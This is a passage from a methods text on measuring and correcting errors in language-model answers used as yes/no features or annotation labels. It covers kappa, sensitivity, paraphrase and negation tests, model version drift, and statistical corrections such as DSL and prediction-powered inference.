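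A model that answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent, and some real models come close to this. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on multiple-choice questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Six of the weakest had almost identical scores on every benchmark, which suggests that they picked the same option number each time. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (+0.79).

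When two wordings of the same yes/no question get different answers for a text, one of the answers is wrong. If this happens for 10% of texts, the two wordings have an average error rate of at least 5%. Agreement between the wordings doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because both answers can be wrong about the same text.

### How overall accuracy hides a failure

Suppose a model answers the question "Does the note say that the patient is homeless?" for 5,000 hospital notes, and the right answer is yes for 200 of them.

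| | Right answer: yes | Right answer: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model answers no | 120 | 4,780 | 4,900 |
| Total | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

The model is right about 4,860 notes, an accuracy of 97.2%, but answering "no" to every note would have scored 96%. It misses 120 of the 200 homeless patients, so its sensitivity, the share of true yeses it finds, is only 40%. Its specificity, the share of true noes it answers correctly, is 99.6%.

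Cohen's kappa corrects the accuracy for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.972. The chance agreement pₑ, calculated from how often each side says yes and no, is 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.942. Kappa is therefore about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the errors are missed yeses or false yeses, so an analyst also needs sensitivity and specificity.

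### A checking procedure

An analyst can check each question in five steps:

1. **Draw a sample that contains enough yeses.** A random 100 notes would include only about four homeless patients, too few to measure sensitivity.
2. **Have two people answer the question separately**, without seeing the model's answers.
3. **Compare the two people with each other.** If their kappa is low, the question is probably unclear and needs rewriting.
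4. **Settle their disagreements, then score the model.** The agreed answers become the reference answers for sensitivity, specificity and kappa.
5. **Rewrite or drop weak questions.** A rewritten question needs a test on new texts, since the old ones influenced its wording.

The simplest way to enrich the sample is to use the model's answers. In the homelessness example, the reviewers could read all 100 notes with a "yes" and a random 245 of the 4,900 with a "no". They would confirm 80 of the yeses and find about six missed patients among the noes. Each of the 245 notes represents 20, so the six represent 120 missed patients, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 120) = 40%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 80/86, or 93%.

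Even the correct estimate is rough because it depends on six notes, and its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 65%. One way to narrow the interval is to read more of the "no" notes that are likely to be wrong, such as those that contain the word "shelter" or have a soft answer near 0.5. These notes need their own weight in the estimate.

Disagreement between two models can also show where errors are likely. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026) compares labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5 for 1,863 sentences from public speakers. In sentences from academics, the models' agreement on how certain the speaker sounded was only 0.46 (kappa), so recent models can still disagree a good deal when a label depends on interpretation. Two trained judges are now labelling about 400 sentences, sampled by type of disagreement.

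How often people agree on a question also helps predict how well a model will answer it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicates annotation tasks from 14 papers and finds that agreement between models and people closely follows agreement among people. If two reviewers can't agree on whether a founder has a strong personal brand, a better model is unlikely to solve the problem. If they agree with each other but not with the model, a clearer prompt or a stronger model may help.

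No single pass mark suits every question, but sensitivity and specificity should add up to well over 100%. Random answers give a total of 100%, whatever the share of yeses. If a question's total is close to that, its answers carry almost no information about what it asks, and the analyst should drop it even if its overall accuracy is high.

### When the question leaves out the boundary

In 2024, Benara and colleagues tested how accurately four language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer yes/no questions for their embedding method. They used 54 datasets, each of which sorts texts by a yes/no question. Average accuracy was fairly high, and GPT-4 scored slightly better than the others, but on "Is the input about math research?" the models scored near the 50% expected from guessing.

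The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry. Most contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistics, and the models answered "yes" for most of the texts. Benara and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of the task and the lack of a prompt written for it. They also point out that these texts averaged more than 50 words, compared with ten in the brain experiments.

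The models weren't clearly wrong, because a chemistry paper full of equations is partly about mathematics. The dataset separates mathematics from neighbouring fields, but that distinction isn't stated in the question. "Is the main result a result in mathematics, and not an application of mathematics to another field?" would be closer to the dataset's distinction. The person who writes a question usually has the contrasting texts in mind, but the model receives only the question and one text. A stronger model would still have to guess the intended distinction, though it may guess correctly more often.

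The sample for checking a question should therefore include texts that almost qualify for a yes but don't. If the other texts had been restaurant reviews, the mathematics question would probably have looked almost perfect.

### Rewording the question

In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. On average, 15–30% of the questions in a benchmark got more than one answer across the original and its five paraphrases, and most models were less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original wording. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning. RACE, a set of English comprehension exams, most resembles reading a supplied text, and its answers were among the least consistent. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

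In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for a task closer to a question feature. The model had to decide what kind of answer a short question called for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question" to 80.8% with one that began "Examine the meaning of the question". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

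On a second task, rating the truth of political statements, the average score hardly changed between prompts. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency", meaning that the model reaches the same wrong answer however the prompt is worded. But two prompts gave a statement the same rating on the six-point scale only 46–71% of the time, depending on the pair. The average can therefore stay steady while many answers change, so an analyst who tests paraphrases should compare the answers for each text.

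### Asking the opposite question

Another test is to ask the opposite question as well. If the answer to "Does the patient smoke?" is yes, the answer to "Is the patient a non-smoker?" should be no.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which options in a list were correct and then, in a separate prompt, which were incorrect. In one case GPT-4 chose C as the correct answer to a maths problem, then listed C among the incorrect answers. The researchers scored the mismatch from 0 to 100, where 0 means both replies imply the same correct options. GPT-4 averaged 40 and Llama 3 8B averaged 80.

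Each score varied by less than one point across five runs of the prompts, so repeating a prompt would not have exposed the problem. Adding a sentence explaining "incorrect options" reduced GPT-4's mismatch on the one dataset where this was tried. Two of the three tasks were maths problems. The third was to identify which equation belonged in an extract from a scientific paper, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on that one, scoring 43.

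Newer models also have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added a "not" to questions that a model had answered correctly. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is then a correct answer. The eight models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 60.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 48.0%. The open models were more likely to keep their original answer when they had been confident of it.

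These percentages are a good reason to keep "not" out of the questions, but they are not error rates for question features. They come from open-ended answers to questions about facts, logic and images, and few people would ask such odd questions about a patient's note.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests a task closer to that of an answering model. Each of its 14,320 prompts contains a short text and a yes/no question about it. In one example, a man called Savir will probably attend a party, and the question is whether he might attend. Hospital notes contain similar hedges, such as "probable pneumonia". The 29 models answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on positive questions and on two kinds of negated question.

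| Model | Positive, right answer yes | Positive, right answer no | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The first two columns are the sensitivity and specificity for positive questions. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right 54.8% of the time overall by answering "yes" to nearly everything. Sonnet 4.6 also leaned towards "yes", and GPT-5.4-mini towards "no". To reveal such biases, Hasan and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, and report the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, or ten counting only positive questions. The best did far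 better on positive questions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, got about 98% of both kinds right.

The sharp drop in the last column may be partly due to the ambiguity of the question. People often say "Is it not correct that …?" when they expect agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could interpret it that way. The safest approach is to ask a plain positive question and let the top model give it a negative weight if necessary. The choice among positive wordings mattered much less, with average accuracy across all 29 models staying between 67.6% and 71.4% for the five the researchers tried.

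### Do "true" and "false" add up to one?

The same test can be applied to a model's probabilities. If a token can only be red or blue, the probabilities of red and blue must add up to 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked for the two probabilities in separate prompts, taken from simulations in which artificial agents revise their opinions after seeing one another's. For Qwen3-4B, the pairs added up to 1.18 on average over 2,304 cases.

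The researchers then built 24 situations, each with exactly two possible outcomes. All three models they tried on these situations had three or four billion parameters, and all three failed the test. The discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase, so a paraphrase test alone would have missed most of it. The agents sometimes saw a record of what had happened, but they mainly weighed other agents' opinions, which is not much like reading a document.

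A soft answer doesn't escape the problem. The usual formula makes the shares of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 within a single prompt, but the answer to the opposite question comes from another prompt and may not match. One repair is to average the two. If p is the probability for the claim and q the probability for its opposite, then

repaired answer = (p + 1 − q) / 2

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.48, the repaired answer is 0.61. The repair guarantees consistency but not accuracy. In the simulations, the repaired answers were more accurate than the better of the two wordings for only one of the three models. Imel and Qi note that a model that always outputs 0.5 would also pass their test.

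### Repeated runs, batches and question order

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. The main cause is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, although small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the probabilities. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare the same two business descriptions 100 times. The probability it gave to the first one ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that this range persisted at temperature zero. The first description was the more probable option every time, so a hard answer, which records only that option, would have stayed the same while the soft answer, the probability itself, varied.

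Averaging several runs makes an answer more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays several times each. By a standard criterion, one run was reliable enough for nine of the models, and two runs were enough for the rest. But on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the strictest model's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient model's, even though all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). More runs would only have measured each model's bias more precisely. Yes/no questions can have the same problem if one model needs much stronger evidence than another before it answers "yes".

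Asking several questions at once also changes the answers. Camuffo and colleagues had models score one business plan from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one. Using one prompt shifted GPT-5's scores by up to 10 points and GPT-4o's by up to 15. Reversing the order of the criteria shifted GPT-5's scores by up to 5 points and GPT-4o mini's by up to 12.

One reason may be the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences each separate judgement. Sunkavalli estimated it from the correlation between a model's marks for different skills that the essays did not explain. Using a separate call for each skill cut the typical unexplained correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in the six cheapest models. An analyst who batches questions to save money should at least keep the same batches in the same order, because adding a question can change the answers to the others.

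### When the answering model changes

Commercial providers update their models, and the model name in an analyst's code may stay the same. For example, *gpt-4o* refers to whichever version the provider currently offers, while *gpt-4o-2024-11-20* refers to a fixed version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends always using the name of a fixed version and recording it with each run. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises keeping the exact prompt as well.

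An unnoticed update to the answering model changes every question feature. The column headings and the weights look the same, but a different model now produces the numbers in the columns. This is why the decision tree by Gao and colleagues needed refitting after its answering model changed.

Updates within one family of models can also change the marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average mark changed in every pair. It fell by 133 points out of 1,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and the newer version agreed less well with the human marks. A school that switched between them would have seen its marks drop sharply even if its students wrote as well as before. The average changed by only 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

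An update can also improve average accuracy while making some answers worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls these cases "negative flips". For example, a hospital's model might become more accurate on smoking overall but less accurate for patients who use e-cigarettes.

The usual safeguard is an audit set, a fixed collection of texts that the analyst runs through the model again whenever it may have changed. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%, but the smallest change required about 100. Yes/no answers contain less information than marks, so detecting a change in them takes more texts. If an update changes 2% of the answers to a question, a set of 20 texts has only a 33% chance of including a changed answer, and it takes 150 texts to raise that chance to 95%. With reference answers for the audit set, the analyst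 can tell whether each change is an improvement.

Using a fixed version postpones the problem, but the provider can still withdraw that version. This happened to one of Sunkavalli's 12 models midway through the study. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

### What several prompts and models gain

Camuffo and colleagues combine many of these precautions in a protocol for research on business strategy. They trace unwanted variation to five sources:

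- **The definition.** Asking which business was "better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" changed the results by about 13 percentage points. They recommend defining each category with observable signs and examples.
- **The wording and context.** Rearranging the clauses of a prompt changed the results by 8 to 28 points, and mentioning a famous backer changed them by about 13. They recommend at least three wordings and removing names that don't matter.
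- **The model's preferences.** Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first business every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. They recommend models from at least two families.
- **The form of the reply.** GPT-4o mini almost always answered "no" to a yes/no question but leaned towards "yes" when it gave a probability. They recommend fixing the format in advance and rejecting invalid replies.
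- **The system.** Versions, hardware and the rule for combining answers all affect the result. They recommend recording the details and keeping an audit set.

Most of these experiments used a single pair of business descriptions, so they show that large effects are possible but not how common they are. The researchers also report an average kappa of 0.026 between six models. This value is not very informative, because kappa is meant to measure whether raters agree on which items get which label, and here all six models judged the same pair.

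For yes/no labels, the protocol recommends at least three wordings, with ten runs of each on one model. The fuller version uses three to five wordings, 20 runs and two models. The analyst combines the runs for each wording first, then the wordings, then the models, normally by majority vote. If the models' kappa is below 0.6, the protocol recommends a method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates how reliable each model is and gives the more reliable ones more weight. It bases these estimates on agreement among the models, without reference answers, so it can go wrong when several models make the same mistakes.

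The full protocol is expensive. For the founder scorecard, its minimum version would take 30 times as many calls and raise the cost of the answers from $21 to about $630. The largest recommended design would cost about $4,200 if the second model's price were the same. An analyst could instead run the full protocol on a few hundred texts to find the unstable questions, and use fewer calls for the rest.

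Voting over several prompts can help a lot when the wording matters. In Liu's question-sorting task, GPT-4o mini's answers to two single prompts had an average agreement of 71%. With votes over ten prompts, agreement rose to 95%, and accuracy rose by about 9%. Some of that agreement may come from shared prompts, since two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts have five in common on average. Benara and colleagues gained only a little by averaging answers across two models and two prompts.

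If three prompts are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when all three fail on the same texts. Ten paraphrases of the mathematics question would probably all have produced the same wrong answer for the chemistry papers, and only a comparison with reference answers would have revealed the error.

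## What wrong answers do to the fitted model, and how to correct for them

Some answers will be wrong even after careful checking. The top model is fitted to the answers, errors included, and gives an unreliable question a smaller weight. That weight is right for prediction as long as the answering model makes the same kinds of errors on new texts. But it is biased as an estimate of something about the world, such as how much heart failure raises the risk of readmission.

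### How errors shrink an effect

The simplest case has one yes/no question and errors that are unrelated to the outcome. Among patients who really have heart failure, those the model misses then return to hospital as often as those it finds, and the same holds among patients without heart failure. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "no" answers that are right. If m₁ is the readmission rate with heart failure and m₀ the rate without it, then

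rate after "yes" = PPV × m₁ + (1 − PPV) × m₀

rate after "no" = (1 − NPV) × m₁ + NPV × m₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have heart failure, and a language model identifies them with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly answers "yes" for 90 of the 100 but also answers "yes" for 90 of the other 900. Half of its 180 "yes" answers are right, so the PPV is 0.50. Of its 820 "no" answers, 810 are right, so the NPV is 0.988. The observed effect is therefore 49% of the true one. If the true readmission rates are 40% with heart failure and 20% without it, the rates after "yes" and "no" are 30% and 20.2%, so the observed difference is just under 10 points instead of 20. The weight in a logistic regression falls by a similar but not identical proportion, from 0.98 to 0.52.

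For prediction, 30% is the correct risk for a patient with a "yes". Replacing the fitted weight with the true weight would overstate that patient's risk.

The loss depends heavily on how common the feature is and on which kind of error the model makes:

| True yeses | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.988 | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.900 | 80% |
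| 10% | 99% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.999 | 52% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.989 | 90% |
| 4% | 40% | 99.6% | 0.80 | 0.976 | 78% |

For a rare feature, false yeses shrink the estimated effect more than false noes do, because they can easily outnumber the true yeses. The homelessness question from the checking example, shown in the last row, misses 60% of homeless patients but preserves more of the effect than the heart failure question, which misses only 10% of its cases.

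The same shrinkage occurs with graded answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* simulates students' performance from a score for how specific their goals are. Random errors in the score cut the slope from 0.49 to 0.29. Adding one point to every score left the slope at 0.49 and changed only the intercept.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

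Errors can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose heart failure doesn't affect readmission, and 20% of all patients return to hospital. The model again finds 90% of the true cases. Among patients without heart failure, it wrongly answers "yes" for 20% of those who will return but only 5% of those who won't, perhaps because sicker patients have longer notes that mention more conditions. The readmission rate is then 33% after a "yes" and 17% after a "no", a gap of 16 points.

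The opposite pattern can reverse an effect. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, and the language model wrongly answers yes for 15% of the patients who stay well and 2% of those who return, heart failure appears to lower the risk by three percentage points. Such answers may still help prediction, because they contain information about the outcome that the question did not ask for (leakage).

In real data, wrong answers can make a weight either too small or too large. Egami and Shin (2026) reanalysed 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. The question feature was whether a complaint accused prefecture (local government) officials of wrongdoing, and the outcome was whether the complaint was reported upwards. With expert answers for every complaint, the weight was −1.039, so an accusation cut the odds of upward reporting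 by about 65%. Three sets of language model answers, all similarly accurate, gave weights from −0.388 to −1.869, or cuts of 32% to 85%. An analyst with only one of these sets could not have known whether its weight was too small or too large.

### How one question's errors change another's weight

When two questions are related, wrong answers to one also change the weight of the other. Suppose the questions are whether a patient has heart failure and whether the patient takes a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Half of all patients have heart failure, and 80% of them take a diuretic, compared with 20% of the rest. Only heart failure affects readmission, raising the rate from 20% to 40%. The language model always answers the diuretic question correctly but gets 20% of the heart failure answers wrong, at random.

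| Model's answer on heart failure | Takes a diuretic | Really has heart failure | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 94% | 38.8% |
| yes | no | 50% | 30.0% |
| no | yes | 50% | 30.0% |
| no | no | 6% | 21.2% |

A "yes" to either question now adds 8.8 points. The true effects are 20 points for heart failure and zero for the diuretic. The diuretic gets a weight because it helps to show which heart failure answers are wrong. That is useful for prediction, but a doctor who read the weights as true effects might conclude that the drug was harmful. Correcting the heart failure answers would remove the diuretic's weight, even if the diuretic question stayed the same.

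### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

Most research on this problem comes from social science, where the language model's label is usually the outcome rather than an input. A typical study compares the share of right-wing statements in two parties' manifestos. If the model's error rates are the same for both parties, the observed difference is the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). When both are 90%, the observed difference is 80% of the true one, however rare right-wing statements are.

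Errors that differ between the groups are again the greater danger. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that the estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of inputs. Different language models make different errors, so the choice of model can change the result.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks with human labels and had 18 models label the texts, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one of the two sets of labels gave a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

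Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a false difference in 26% of the cases without a real one. They missed 32% of the real differences and reversed another 4%. The overall error rate was 31%, weighting cases with and without a real difference equally. For the smallest models it was 50%, about the same as the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

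Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels, that counts as a missed effect, and error rates approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold. But errors were still common far from the threshold. The models tested were from GPT-4o's generation, so current ones may do better.

The study's title refers to the possibility of cheating by choosing a model and prompt that give the desired result. A researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed 68% of the real differences. This required at least 90 combinations to choose from, but even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have found a false difference in 70% of cases. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt publicly in advance and reporting every combination tried.

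Tests that used only 100 human labels found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% for tests that also used uncorrected model labels. They also missed more effects, because 100 texts contain little information. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%.

### Correcting with a sample of human answers

Statistical corrections combine the language model's labels for all texts with human labels for some. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such correction, design-based supervised learning (DSL), because confidence intervals can be wrong even when the labels are highly accurate. In one of the paper's simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

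For an error-prone outcome, DSL works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of texts for experts to label, and record each text's chance q of selection.
2. Split all the texts into several parts. For each part, use the expert-labelled texts in the other parts to train a small model that predicts the expert's label from the language model's label and other known variables. Call its prediction g.
3. Calculate a corrected label for every text:

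   corrected label = g + (r / q) × (h − g)

Here h is the expert's label, and r is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not.
4. Run the regression with the corrected labels as the outcome.

Suppose the prediction g is 0.8, the expert's label would be 0, and the chance of selection q is 10%. If the text is selected, its corrected label is 0.8 + 10 × (0 − 0.8) = −7.2. Otherwise, its label stays at 0.8. Neither number makes sense as a label, but the average over many such texts is 0.1 × (−7.2) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, which matches the expert's label. The correction works even when the predictions are bad, because it depends only on the known chance of selection. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and the results more precise.

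On a dataset about misinformation, a language model labeled 77.6% of the items correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the share of misinformation, calculated from the model's labels alone, contained the true share in under 1% of trials. Using DSL to combine those labels with 100 expert labels raised this to 96%. DSL's typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone.

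Prediction-powered inference (PPI), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the same idea but can take the language model's labels as they are, without training another model. To estimate a share, it calculates

estimate = average model label on the unreviewed texts + average of (human label − model label) on the reviewed texts

In the homelessness example, the model answers "yes" for 2% of notes. If reviewers find 20 homeless patients in a random sample of 500 notes and the model found 10, the correction adds two percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4%, which is the true share.

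Reviewers alone would also have arrived at 4%, but PPI makes the estimate more precise. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the gain in precision. With 5,000 notes and 500 reviewed, PPI reduces the variance by about 22%, as much as reviewing 140 more notes would, even though the model misses most homeless patients.

The model's labels can also add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1, chosen from the data, where 0 ignores the model's labels and 1 gives ordinary PPI. With few human labels, that choice is uncertain. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the model's labels help only if their correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The threshold is 0.2 for 27 human labels and 0.1 for 102.

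Both methods have conditions that are easy to break. Ordinary PPI requires a simple random sample of texts. An analyst who deliberately reviews more of the texts that the model answered "yes" for can use DSL instead, which accounts for unequal chances of selection. The analyst also can't correct the estimates with human answers that helped train the predictor. Song and colleagues found that such reuse made the intervals too narrow on housing data. Reusing human answers that guided how a question was rewritten probably causes the same problem.

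### When the error is in an input

In a question-based model, the errors are in the inputs, and Egami and colleagues state that their 2023 method doesn't cover text as a predictor. Putting the corrected labels into the regression as inputs doesn't work, because the calculation squares its inputs, and although corrected labels such as −7.2 and 0.8 average out correctly, their squares don't.

The solution is to correct the calculation instead of the answers. A linear or logistic regression without a penalty chooses its weights so that the prediction errors, multiplied by each input, add up to zero. Each text therefore contributes one term, (y − p) × x, to the sum for each input. The version of DSL that Egami and Shin describe corrects these terms:

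corrected term = term with predicted x + (r / q) × (term with human x − term with predicted x)

A simpler approach corrects the weights after fitting. Suppose that on 500 reviewed texts the weight is 1.1 with human answers and 0.6 with the language model's answers, and that the language model's answers for all 5,000 texts give 0.5. With the language model's answers, the weight was 0.1 higher on the sample than on the full set, so the weight from human answers was probably too high as well, and the corrected weight is 1.1 + (0.5 − 0.6) = 1.0. Song and colleagues describe a family of methods that work this way, including when the language model's answers are inputs to the fitted model.

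According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the R packages *dsl* and *pspa* can correct errors in both inputs and outcomes, while *ppi_py*, *postpi*, *psps* and *ipd* can correct only those in outcomes.

Question-based models need more human review than single-label studies. Errors in the answers to one question change the weights of others, so reviewers have to answer every question for each sampled text. For an eight-question model and 500 texts, that is 4,000 answers. The chance of selecting a text may depend on its outcome, so the sample can favour informative cases. In the founder data, reviewers could read all 158 successful profiles and a random 5% of the others, about 560 in total. A simple random sample of that size would include only about 11 successes.

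The corrections also assume that the list of questions is fixed. They don't remove the bias that arises when an analyst uses the same outcomes both to choose the questions and to estimate their weights.

### Three imperfect annotators and no reference answers

Egami and Shin propose a method for cases where reliable human answers aren't available. Like Dawid–Skene, it uses agreement among annotators to estimate how often each one is wrong. It needs at least three annotators, which can be different language models.

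Three annotators can answer a yes/no question in eight combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of yeses, and each annotator's sensitivity and rate of false yeses. The seven frequencies determine the seven unknowns if the annotators' errors are independent, all three annotators' answers are informative, and at least one annotator is known to be better than chance.

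The method then rescales each answer:

rescaled answer = (answer − rate of false yeses) / (sensitivity − rate of false yeses)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-yes rate of 10%, a "yes" becomes 1.125 and a "no" becomes −0.125. For texts whose true answer is yes, the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. For the others it is 0. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the three rescaled answers, the method combines them as

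H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

H has the same correct averages, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel out. The regression then weights each text's "yes" version by H and its "no" version by 1 − H.

The assumption that errors are independent is difficult to satisfy, because language models often fail on the same texts. Egami and Shin relax it by letting the error rates depend on measured features of the text, such as its length or its embedding. Errors can then have common causes, as long as the features capture those causes. Egami and Shin also recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts. With four or more annotators, part of the assumption can be tested, but passing the test doesn't prove that the errors are independent.

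In a simulation with independent errors, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a majority vote of the same three annotators. The Chinese complaints are a harder test because nobody knows whether the errors are independent. The last column shows how often each method's 95% interval contained the expert benchmark across 500 resamples of the data.

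| Method | Expert answers used | Weight | Intervals containing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers only | 1,412 | −1.039 | – |
| One model, uncorrected | 0 | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15–57% |
| Three models, corrected | 0 | −0.844 | 86% |
| DSL | 500 | −1.279 | 98% |

The method is far better than no correction, but its intervals are still somewhat too narrow. Two of its three annotators were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which may well make some of the same errors. DSL is safer when reviewers can answer the questions for even a few hundred texts.

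### Keeping the probabilities

The extra information in soft answers may be about something other than the question, as it seemed to be in CHiLL. This does not harm a corrected regression, because the human answers still define what the analyst is measuring.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested soft labels with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and protest reports. The soft labels were the probabilities each model gave for every category, and the hard label was the most probable category. The labels were again the outcomes in the regressions. The table shows the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for Sonnet 5 with 300 comments and 450 protest reports labelled by humans.

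| Method | Hate speech, hard | Hate speech, soft | Protests, hard | Protests, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.51 | 5.16 | 3.47 | 3.46 |
| PPI | 5.67 | 4.84 | 5.34 | 4.38 |
| DSL | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.19 | 5.19 |

Soft labels were better than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset with either correction, but in only five without correction. They reduced the error by 3–21% with PPI and by 0.6–4% with DSL. The gain is smaller with DSL, probably because its trained predictor already corrects for some of the faults of hard labels. For the news sentences and protest reports, soft labels reduced the human labelling needed for a given precision by about 6–12%. The reduction was smaller for hate speech, and with one model there was none.

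PPI with hard labels was less accurate here than human labels alone, which is the problem *PPI++* addresses. DSL was more accurate than human labels alone in every combination. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone were the best choice on average once there were 1,000 of them. But they counted wrong conclusions about significance, while Wang and Li measured the size of the error.

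On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels came closest, because the bias from Sonnet 5's errors was smaller than the random noise from a correction based on 450 human labels. But an analyst would have needed human labels to know this.

### How many human answers a project needs

A model used only for prediction doesn't need human answers for correction, although some are still needed to check the questions. For a model whose weights will be interpreted, Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5–10% of the texts, which would be 250 to 500 of 5,000 hospital notes. Wang and Li used 100 to 450 labeled texts from collections of about 3,000 to 4,300, and Egami and Shin used 500 of 1,412 complaints.

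Precision depends mostly on the number of human answers and how many of them are yeses, so a percentage is only a rough guide. One hundred human answers were enough for DSL to estimate a simple share, but estimating a weight takes more. If 10% of patients have heart failure, a random sample of 500 notes includes about 50 from patients with the condition. Using human answers alone, a 20-point difference in readmission would then have a margin of about 14 points either way. With 2,000 notes, the margin falls to about seven points. A correction that also uses the model's answers may narrow these margins, but in the studies above it typically reduced the error by only 5–20% compared with human labels alone.

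Neuse and colleagues measured 9.4 minutes per patient for manual chart review. At that rate, reviewing 500 patients would take about 78 hours. Every correction that relies on human answers also assumes those answers are correct, so it can't remove a mistake that the reviewers make consistently.

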